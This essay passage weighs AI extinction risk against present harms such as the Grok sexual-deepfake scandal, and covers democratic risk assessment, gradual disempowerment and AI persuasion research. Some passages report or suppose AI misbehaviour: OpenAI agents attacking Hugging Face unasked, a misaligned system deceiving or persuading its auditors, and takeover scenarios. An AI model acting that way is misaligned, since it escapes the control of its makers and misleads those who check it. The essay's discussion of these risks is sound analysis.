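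Kielos-Marçal's idea seems to be that men who are used to dominating others imagine that a stronger being would do the same to them. That may be true of some men, but surveys tend to find that women are more worried about AI than men are, so the worry doesn't seem to be mainly male. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that women were less optimistic than men about AI, both among the public and among people who work on it. The questions were about AI in general, so a woman worried about deepfakes or her job would count as worried, and the survey doesn't show that women fear extinction more than men do. Kielos-Marçal could still be right about the few men who run AI companies.

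In an article for Daily Maverick, Janine Deselaers and Janet Heard of Stellenbosch University in South Africa agree with Gebru that AI companies stir up fear of extinction to avoid discussing real harms. They add violence against women and sexual minorities to her list of harms. They mention the murders of nine women within months in Ekurhuleni, near Johannesburg, and argue that misogyny on social media shapes the attitudes behind such killings. They think AI makes this worse because one person can now run a harassment campaign that used to need many people. They cite a UN Women survey of female journalists, campaigners and human rights defenders. Seventy per cent had suffered violence online, and AI had played a part in the abuse of almost a quarter.

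Deselaers and Heard reject "an abstract slowdown of AI development" and want rules that target the money platforms make from misogyny. They are right that a pause would do little for the women they have in mind, because the tools for harassing them already exist. However, they don't show that AI contributed to the nine murders, or that anyone neglected those women because of talk about superintelligence. A government could also both pause the training of the most advanced models and regulate platforms' revenue.

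### The reply that extinction would kill women too

People who put extinction first can easily reply to all three pieces that women would die too. The invented $1 billion grant described earlier saves 82,000 lives in expectation, about 41,000 of them female. Someone who cared only about women would still have a strong reason to prevent extinction, as well as some catastrophes that people would survive. A worldwide regime that permanently denied women their freedom might well count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, since it would drastically curtail what half of humanity could do.

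This shows that feminists have a stake in AI safety, but not that they should give up anything for it. Any extra money AI safety needs could come from AI companies' profits or the defence budget rather than from women's refuges. The reply also covers only deaths, and a woman whose partner hits her needs protection however long humanity survives.

### Nearly 35,000 ways to make a deepfake

Deepfakes are useful for comparing these arguments because they are already causing harm. Yet officials have often treated sexual deepfakes as a minor part of the subject. In Prospect's interview *Laura Bates* (2025), the campaigner describes a 22-page Europol report on deepfakes that mentions women once and gives two short paragraphs to sexual images. She says that 98 per cent of deepfakes are pornographic and that 99 per cent of those show women. Bates complains that people worry about future threats to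 male politicians and to democracy when thirty female politicians in Britain have already appeared in hundreds of sexual deepfakes, with 12.6 million views. Those officials ranked a possible harm to everyone above an actual harm to women, even though superintelligence was not at issue.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied the tools used to make deepfakes. Anyone can download an open image generator such as Stable Diffusion and train it further on photographs of one person to produce convincing new pictures of her. The usual technique leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, which requires as few as 20 photographs, a powerful home computer and about 15 minutes. People then share these add-ons on public websites for others to download.

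The three researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, first collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on one such site, Civitai. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. They then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of two popular generators, from Civitai and Hugging Face, to see which were for making pictures of a particular person. Just over 2,000 were, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. Some of the women were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

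The figure of nearly 35,000 therefore counts models, not images or victims. Several models may depict the same person, and one model can produce any number of pictures. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so they can't say how many of the models people used to make sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude", but they had reason to be discreet because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. The site did not clearly ban models that could make such images, so an uploader could advertise one with a non-sexual picture. The study also misses everything people made at home and kept private.

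Civitai was much better at keeping out models of children. It had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found none on the site meant to produce realistic pictures of minors. This suggests the thousands of models of women remained because nobody had tried very hard to remove them.

### Grok

In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported in separate articles that Civitai had banned content depicting real people and that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would digitally undress women in public posts on X, his social network. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites both articles. xAI therefore had about seven months' warning before the practice became a worldwide scandal.

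In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women and children, usually by putting them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

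Several people tried to work out how many of the images were sexual. In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined a sample from the first days. The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) gives a one-day count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Conger and colleagues made their own estimate for The New York Times and reported another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats CCDH's figures.

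| Who counted | Dates | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, 81% of them women |
| Oh | 24 hours on 5–6 January | Images that Grok's account posted | About 6,700 an hour were suggestive or "nudifying" |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images, which two AI models sorted and people checked in part | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
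| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | A random sample of 20,000 images | 65% of 4.6 million, or 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children |

The estimates agree fairly well. Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 images a day, the newspaper's to 200,000 and CCDH's to about 270,000. CCDH's is the highest partly because CCDH also counted men and children, and treated anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented. Its three million may therefore include pictures that people requested of themselves, though probably not many. A policy brief, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that 95 per cent of the requests in its sample were replies to other people's posts, and that 83 per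 cent of the people asking appeared to be male.

The estimate for children is the least precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could make the true number a fifth higher or lower. The count may also be off because it can be hard to tell a girl of 17 from a woman of 19.

On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users. A week later, it said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account on X to put real people in revealing clothes. A follow-up by AI Forensics (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. But users could still make more explicit pictures through Grok's own website and app. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised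 images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

### The laws

Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that British, French, German and Indian officials quickly and publicly threatened consequences, and that the European Commission called Grok's outputs illegal and told X to keep the relevant documents until the end of 2026. By contrast, Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) found that Grok was still operating in the United States on 19 January with little government intervention.

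The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but platforms had a year to set up the removal process, so this duty did not yet apply in January. Even if it had applied, it would not have stopped new images from appearing. At the rate Oh measured, Grok would have posted more than 320,000 of them in the 48 hours after a woman complained. The Act also mainly covers nudity and sexual acts, which leaves out many pictures of women in bikinis.

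Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 made it an offence to share sexual deepfakes, but critics complained that making them remained legal. In June 2025, Parliament passed a law against creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without their consent. The government brought that offence into force only in February 2026, after the scandal over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. In the European Union, bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, eleven months after the worst week of the scandal, according to The National Law Review.

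Legislators passed these laws while public argument about extinction from AI was at its loudest, which is some evidence against the claim that such talk draws attention away from women's safety. The laws came late, but there is no evidence that concern about superintelligence delayed them. They do least about the kind of tool that Hawkins and colleagues studied. A man who downloads a model that generates images of his neighbour, and keeps the images on his own computer, may be breaking British law, but no platform will see them and she may never find out.

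### From deepfakes to loss of control

A feminist could also argue that stopping deepfakes would help prepare companies and regulators for more dangerous AI. If they can't deal with such an obvious harm, they are unlikely to manage a superintelligence, so people who fear extinction should want them to learn on the easier problem.

The Grok case gives this argument some support. xAI left the feature running after journalists exposed it, and X first responded by restricting it to paying customers. X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. According to the Clayman Institute's *Gender, Power, and AI*, xAI also sued over a proposed Colorado law that would have required companies to test AI systems for bias when using them in decisions about healthcare, hiring or housing. The Justice Department joined the suit, and legislators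 substantially weakened the bill. A company that behaves like this when the victims are strangers and the feature brings in traffic may well neglect safety in more dangerous systems. But xAI may also be worse than its rivals, so the case is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole.

Hawkins and colleagues explain that filters do little to prevent misuse of downloadable models, because people who run a model on their own computers can remove its filters or train it to do something new. The same would be true of an open model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody could recall that model after its release, even if the law required it.

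The deepfakes are much weaker evidence about loss of control. Grok did what its users asked, and when X finally tightened the restrictions, the number of sexual images in its public replies fell within days. The company could control the system but was slow to do so. People who fear a misaligned superintelligence worry about a system that its makers want to restrain and can't. Even a conscientious company with a perfect record on deepfakes could face that problem, and the record wouldn't help it much. The company's incentives also differ, because sexual deepfakes hurt women who may not even use the product, whereas an AI that escaped from xAI would threaten xAI itself. The July attack on Hugging Face is better evidence about loss of control, because OpenAI's agents did something nobody had asked them to do and the company took days to realise that the agents were its own.

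Some work on deepfakes could still make advanced AI safer. A regulator that learned to demand a company's records and switch off a dangerous feature within hours could do the same with other AI systems. Taking down one picture would not help prevent extinction, but it is what a woman wanted on 5 January, when she found a sexualised image of herself on X and wrote, "Immediately delete this."

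## The dispute over who judges existential risk, and why public knowledge matters to it

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked inside the small academic field that studies existential risk, unlike most of the feminists who criticised extinction talk. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and Kemp was at a similar centre in Cambridge. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, calls the study of global catastrophes vital but argues that a few people with unusual values were deciding which catastrophes mattered most.

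### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the field's most influential outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should aim for the largest possible sum of welfare. Transhumanism is the hope that people will turn into beings with longer and richer lives, and strong longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future should often decide what we do now. Few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men.

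These values affect what counts as an existential risk. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom included any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. Under this definition, if people lived sustainably and equally for a billion years without much new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. Toby Ord's definition refers more vaguely to the loss of humanity's potential, and he suggests making humanity safe first and working out what that potential is later. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect this potential without first deciding which futures are worth having.

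Their criticism is a good argument against treating stagnation as a catastrophe, but they accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. It also weakens Bostrom's calculation, which depends on future lives, more than Shulman and Thornley's, which counts only people alive today.

Cremer and Kemp also think the field's methods favour speculative dangers, because researchers tend to ask whether a hazard could kill everyone by itself. It is easier to describe such a scenario for AI, where there is little data to contradict it, than for climate change, where there is a lot. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much each event raises the overall chance of extinction, including by weakening societies that then face another threat. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided some evidence about AI, but little about whether it could cause extinction.

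Finally, Cremer and Kemp worry that attempts to prevent catastrophe can be dangerous too. Bostrom has discussed fitting everyone with a "freedom tag", a set of cameras and microphones that officials would monitor, in case a future technology let almost anybody cause mass destruction. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify such powers and then keep them. They point out that fear of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

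### Asking the people who bear the risk

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions and to separate how likely extinction is from how bad it would be. They want the field to learn from climate science and disaster research, and to recruit people with different values and backgrounds. Above all, they want citizens' assemblies to debate the field's policy recommendations, and ordinary citizens to approve them before anyone acts on them.

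Physicists had a similar argument two decades earlier, over whether experiments at a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that scientists were deciding what chance of disaster was acceptable by their own standards, which might not be representative. A physicist or an engineer at an AI company may be the best person to estimate the chance that their work will cause a disaster, but that expertise doesn't show what chance everybody else should accept.

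Cremer and Kemp expect democratic decisions to be wiser as well as fairer, because varied groups make fewer mistakes and voters won't agree to their own destruction. This is too optimistic in some ways. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of pandemics suggests that voters do little to reward prevention. People not yet born, who have the most to lose on Bostrom's view, have no vote. Since hardly any Americans name AI as the country's main problem, a quick poll might put extinction risk near the bottom of the public's priorities. An assembly would at least give its members time to learn about the subject, and Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that people often become more concerned as they learn more.

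### Pressure from funders, and the field's replies

In a forum post accompanying the paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, mostly because they feared offending funders. They said the disagreement had cost them friends, collaborators and mentors, though other colleagues had given helpful criticism of the draft. Cremer's later essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) says that disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions had become "rather exhausting", and that she and Kemp hoped to make room for other approaches. In MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), Kemp said that a few funders favour ideas they already like, consciously or not, so "You have to speak that language to move higher up the hierarchy".

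This is the authors' own account, and they didn't name the people who had put pressure on them. They still published the paper, after nearly two dozen people had reviewed it. But the field's dependence on a few donors makes the account plausible. Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021, and a researcher with only one likely employer or funder has reason to be careful.

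Some effective altruists welcomed the criticism. When Griffes (2023) posted a link to *How effective altruists ignored risk* on a forum, one reader found "some very legitimate concerns" in it and hoped Cremer would stay involved. In 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism held a contest for critiques of the movement, and the FTX Future Fund, a large donor that collapsed that November, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for critical views on AI. Prizes can encourage new arguments, but the donor still decides which critics to pay.

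Others opposed giving the community more control. A post against some of Cremer's reforms, linked in the notes to an interview with both authors on the podcast Critiques of EA (2023), says in its title that the community "does not own its donors' money". That is a good reason not to let an assembly spend a billionaire's fortune. It is a weaker objection when the same donor pays for advice to governments, because a surveillance law or a ban on AI research affects people who never took the money.

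### Whom the judges believe

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines testimonial injustice as giving someone too little credibility because of prejudice. Her main example is from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth.

Hermeneutical injustice happens when people can't understand an experience, or explain it to others, because society lacks the concept they need and people like them have had little say in forming such concepts. In the 1970s, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she didn't know how to describe why she had left and cited personal reasons, so officials turned her down. Wood and other women then settled on the term "sexual harassment" for what had happened to her.

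Both kinds of injustice can hide a danger from the people whose job is to find it. Many of the parents whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused of fraud came from immigrant families. They said they had done nothing wrong, but officials believed the risk profiles instead. If officials had taken the parents seriously, they might have found the fault years earlier. The concepts people use can also hide a harm. A funder who sorts every problem by lives saved per dollar, or by whether it could end humanity, may overlook one that fits neither scheme. According to MIT Technology Review, William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, suggested in 2018 that he would recommend a change in the structure of power only if he saw an argument that opposing inequality in that way was the best thing to do. People who campaign against inequality would have to make their case in his terms before he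 would put it first.

However, disagreeing with someone is not an injustice in Fricker's sense, so a person who has listened carefully to Gebru and still thinks superintelligence is the larger danger has not wronged her. A claim also doesn't become false because a narrow group makes it. Of the effective altruists surveyed in 2020, 71 per cent were men and 76 per cent were white, but this has no bearing on whether a misaligned AI could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may be right.

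More varied judges might also put extinction first. The international panel in Saeri and colleagues' study ranked weapons and dangerous capabilities above discrimination. Ordinary citizens might differ from the field mainly about the remedy. Cremer and Kemp criticise Ord for recommending research into safe superintelligence instead of slowing or stopping AI development. An assembly that wanted to stop AI development would agree with Ord about the danger, and its decision wouldn't necessarily send any money to schools or refuges.

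### How many small harms could end in collapse

Cremer and Kemp's idea that lesser harms can weaken a society until something destroys it leads to a different answer to the reprioritisation argument. Kasirzadeh (2024) develops this idea for AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She defines a decisive risk as the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or permanent decline, such as a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. If accumulative risk is real, Hinton was wrong to separate existential dangers from Gebru's concerns, because some of those concerns could become existential.

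Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which AI runs much of daily life and has made several problems worse at once:

- **Manipulation.** Deepfakes and propaganda that AI has tailored to each person make public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. People can't tell whether a document, or a message from a friend, is real.
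- **Surveillance and lost trust.** Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves.
- **Economic instability.** Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and rival blocs have split the global economy.
- **Loss of rights.** Constant monitoring leads to discriminatory profiling and discourages dissent.

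None of these problems threatens humanity by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Financial markets, already weakened by AI manipulation, collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to believe officials or one another, which makes order harder to restore. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

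Each step is fairly easy to believe except the last. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. But the world also recovered, partly because the same connections let scientists in different countries share data and vaccines. If people rebuilt after a century, the collapse would be one of the worst events in history but not an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her claim, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, which the scenario supports better.

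Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh agrees that the complexity is real, and argues that regulators should therefore monitor each sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do, while a central body oversees the most advanced AI. She wants researchers to give the accumulation of social harms as much attention as the failures of superintelligence. Equal attention would need a further argument, because even if there are two routes to disaster, they may not be equally likely or equally easy to block.

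*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and others, describes a different slow route. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to look after people. Those reasons weaken if AI comes to do the work, supply the revenue and fight the wars. Companies and governments may gain an advantage over their competitors by handing decisions to AI, and people could eventually lose the power to take any of those decisions back. Earlier writers had described parts of this process. The paper cites Critch and Russell, who warned in 2023 of a gradual transfer of control as firms automate and prefer to trade with other automated firms.

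In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions break down, whereas in Kulveit's they may work better than ever but stop serving people, without any blackout or war. This difference matters when choosing a project, because backup power stations would help in the first case but not in the second, where a sturdier automated economy might even be harder to resist. Too little public trust prevents recovery from Kasirzadeh's blackout, but in Kulveit's scenario people who trust AI too readily may hand over control sooner.

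*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption is hard to reconcile with failing electricity grids and broken trade, which would make it difficult to produce chips and run data centres. A society in slow decline might therefore lose its most dangerous AI before AI destroyed it.

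### Knowledge and trust as protection

Both accounts support an instrumental argument for epistemic work, which is that protecting public knowledge makes catastrophe less likely. To avoid a catastrophe, people have to notice that something is going wrong, agree that it is, and act in time. They can't do this if they don't know what is true or whom to believe, so manipulation and lost trust make catastrophe more likely. The argument also applies to decisive risks, since somebody has to believe an auditor who finds that a model is deceiving its makers. Even if AI ends up doing most research, people will have to judge whether to trust the results.

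The best evidence on AI's power to change minds comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Several of the researchers work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which supported the study. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

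The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. In most groups, the best four won between £250 and £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
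|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

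AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, about 37 for unrestricted AI and 12 for the slowed version, strongly predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

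This last finding is the most worrying for the instrumental argument, because it suggests that many confident errors can persuade people about as well as the truth. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

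The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes discussing policy questions with a stranger, which few voters would do for a political campaign. The researchers also stopped persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which may have slowed the humans. AI might do worse face to face, or against a friend or doctor people already trust. It might do better if people talk to it every day, but nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

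Even without those limits, the study would establish only part of the instrumental argument. It shows that AI can change opinions for a while and that people don't easily filter out its mistakes, but not that a society exposed to such systems becomes worse at noticing danger. An accurate AI could leave people better informed, and a campaigner could use one to warn them about AI. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system might win over its auditors, but they tested members of the public, not auditors, who can check records and consult colleagues.

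The study also doesn't show which projects would help. A platform could try limiting the speed and length of AI's messages, which removed its advantage in a single conversation. But an AI limited this way was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and it could talk to a million people at once.

### The work this argument would drop

Justifying a project in this way means showing that it makes society better at finding and correcting mistakes. A rule requiring AI companies to report incidents promptly could pass that test. It might have helped OpenAI realise sooner that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which took it days, and officials could measure whether detection got faster. A course on misinformation would have to leave its students better than other people at recognising false claims months later, and still able to believe true ones. Greater trust isn't a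 success by itself, because people who trust a careless official or an inaccurate chatbot are less likely to notice when either is wrong.

A project could pass the test and still not be the best use of the money. A donor who cared only about extinction should fund local newspapers only if doing so would reduce the risk at least as much as spending the same sum on AI safety, and nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

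Many worthwhile projects would fail the test. A refuge, a history of medieval farming or a recording of a dying language may do nothing for a country's ability to detect dangerous AI. Some work against epistemic injustice would fail too, because the argument gives officials a reason to believe the Dutch parents, whose complaints could have exposed a faulty system, but not a woman whose complaint reveals nothing about any wider danger. Carmita Wood deserved a fair hearing because she was telling the truth about what had happened to her, whether or not it could help prevent a larger disaster.

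## C. S. Lewis, Samuel Scheffler and the worth of other pursuits when the end may be near

If a historian should keep writing about medieval farming while AI might kill everyone, it must be because that work matters for its own sake. C. S. Lewis, who taught English literature at Oxford, defended such work in *Learning in War-Time* (1939), a sermon for students who wondered whether the Second World War had made their studies frivolous.

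### Learning in wartime

Lewis preached the sermon in the university church on 22 October 1939, according to the C.S. Lewis Institute (2019). Britain had been at war for seven weeks. He asked on the students' behalf why anyone should begin work they would probably never finish, and how they could care about it while their friends' lives and the liberties of Europe were at stake.

Lewis answers that the war "creates no absolutely new situation". People have always lived close to death, and some danger or injustice has always seemed to justify putting off art and learning. If they had waited for safety, they would never have started. So if learning is worthwhile in peacetime, it is worthwhile in war. He mentions people who worked on theorems in besieged cities and argued about metaphysics in condemned cells, but accepts that these examples show only what people are like, not whether they are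 right.

Lewis also doubts that people who give up learning will devote the time to the war. As a soldier in the First World War, he had expected life in the trenches to be all war, but found that the nearer men got to the front line, the less they talked about the campaign. A student who stops reading good books, he says, will read bad ones. If so, the reprioritisation argument may overestimate what people would gain by dropping other interests. An engineer who takes a job in AI safety adds forty hours a week to the work, but someone who gives up novels because of superintelligence may spend the evenings reading frightening posts about it.

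Lewis's best example is that people who live on a dangerous coast may have a duty to learn life-saving, and one of them may have to die trying to save a drowning man. But Lewis says a person who talked of nothing else, and wanted all other activities to stop until everyone could swim, would be a "monomaniac". He calls rescue "a duty worth dying for, but not worth living for", and thinks the same of military service.

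Lewis was speaking to students whose country had allowed them to stay at Oxford. He thought people had a duty to join the war, and he wasn't asking for students to be excused from it. In 1939 the government decided who would fight and who could study. No one makes that decision for AI risk, so engineers and donors have to decide for themselves whether they should change what they do.

### What a secular reader can accept

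Much of the sermon depends on Christianity. Lewis says that every student is on the way to heaven or hell, and that if learning is defensible despite that, it is also defensible during a war. He believes that God gives people no appetite without a proper purpose, so their appetite for knowledge must have one. Readers who reject this lose Lewis's explanation of why learning matters. They can still assume that understanding something is good in itself, but the sermon doesn't show that it is.

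Neither the example of the drowning man nor the demand for consistency depends on religion. Someone who thinks a historian shouldn't study medieval farming while AI threatens humanity has to explain why the historian was entitled to study it in 1995, when children were dying of malaria. Lewis also says learning is useful because people who know the past are less likely to believe the "great cataract of nonsense" that comes from the press and radio of their own time. A secular reader can accept this too, but it makes history important as a means to something else, like the work on public knowledge that might help people notice a dangerous AI.

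A strict utilitarian would reply that the historian should have been fighting malaria in 1995. A less demanding reply is that extinction differs from the dangers people have always lived with. Lewis points out that "100 per cent of us die" and that war can't raise the percentage, but this would not comfort a thirty-year-old woman with a curable infection. Nobody can abolish death, so a historian who ignores mortality neglects no useful work. But people may be able to prevent extinction, and an hour spent studying medieval farming could have gone towards that effort.

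The objection weakens Lewis's remarks about mortality more than the rest of the sermon. People could also affect the outcome of the war, and he still thought that some of them should study. But Lewis reassures his students that the significance of their work may become clear only to "men who come after", and human extinction caused by AI, unlike the war, would leave no such people.

### Darts and the atomic bomb

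Nine years later, *On Living in an Atomic Age* (Lewis, 1948) told readers to live as they would have lived in the sixteenth century, when plague struck London almost every year. If the bomb came, it should find them teaching, bathing the children or playing darts with friends, not "huddled together like frightened sheep". This is good advice about fear of the bomb and equally good advice about fear of AI. It doesn't tell anyone what to work on, since people who spend all day on AI safety can still spend their evenings with family and friends.

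Lewis then considers the objection that the bomb, unlike the plague, could destroy civilisation for good. He replies that the stars will burn out anyway, and that even billions of years are negligible compared with the dead time before and after them. When someone reposted the essay on an internet forum for readers worried about AI, a commenter objected that it matters a lot if humanity dies out thousands or millions of times sooner than it otherwise would. The commenter is right, because the billion years in Bostrom's calculation would have worth even though they would end too. Lewis partly concedes this when he says that passengers on a sinking ship would still care to hear that the boiler might blow up now.

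Lewis spends the rest of the essay arguing that human values would be meaningless if nature were all that existed, which a secular reader need not accept. But his closing claim doesn't depend on this. He says that humanity's survival is not worth having except by "honourable and merciful means", and that a nation determined to survive at any cost is likely to destroy itself. Cremer and Kemp similarly feared that governments would use threats such as AI to justify permanent surveillance. Lewis's principle forbids cruelty in the name of survival, but it wouldn't stop a university from moving money from its history department to AI safety, since that isn't dishonourable.

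Bertrand Russell and ten scientists, including Albert Einstein, responded to nuclear weapons very differently in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which led to the Pugwash conferences of scientists on disarmament. It followed a BBC broadcast Russell gave in December 1954, as McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* recounts. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They called the destruction of great cities "one of the minor disasters", because even if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover within a few centuries. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk also distinguishes disasters humanity could recover from and those it could not.

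The Russell-Einstein Manifesto asked readers to set aside their feelings about communism, if they could, and to think of themselves only as members of a species in danger. Near the end it says, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest". "The rest" meant mainly the quarrels between East and West that could have started a nuclear war. Out of context, the line sounds like a demand to drop every other concern, and feminists at the time of Greenham Common objected to appeals of that kind. The signatories wanted governments to settle the East-West quarrels peacefully and didn't call them unimportant. Setting those quarrels aside would also have made nuclear war less likely, whereas setting aside violence against women does nothing to make AI safer.

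### Thirty days after your death

Lewis's scholars could count on successors. In *The Afterlife*, two lectures that became part of his book *Death and the Afterlife*, the New York University philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) asks what would happen if people couldn't. He asks readers to suppose they know that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. The asteroid wouldn't shorten their own lives, but Scheffler thinks most people would still be profoundly dismayed, and that many of the things they do would come to seem pointless.

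The activities most at risk are those that may succeed only in the distant future, or whose value lies in helping many people over a long time. Cancer research fits both descriptions. Scheffler also mentions much social and political activism, and efforts to reform institutions and protect the environment. He thinks people would be less inclined to have children. He is less sure about art and scholarship, which usually assume an audience. Relief from severe pain would matter as much as before, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance.

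People might react like this only because their friends and children would die early. To rule that out, Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die prematurely, but the human race is ageing towards extinction. James imagines widespread apathy, in which even music and sex lose much of their appeal. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but he conjectures that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this the "afterlife conjecture", using "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death.

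Scheffler distinguishes three claims about how value depends on this afterlife:

- **Attitudinal:** many things would matter less to people if they stopped believing that humanity would continue.
- **Evaluative:** those things would actually be less valuable if humanity weren't going to continue.
- **Justificatory:** people have good reason to care about those things only if humanity will continue.

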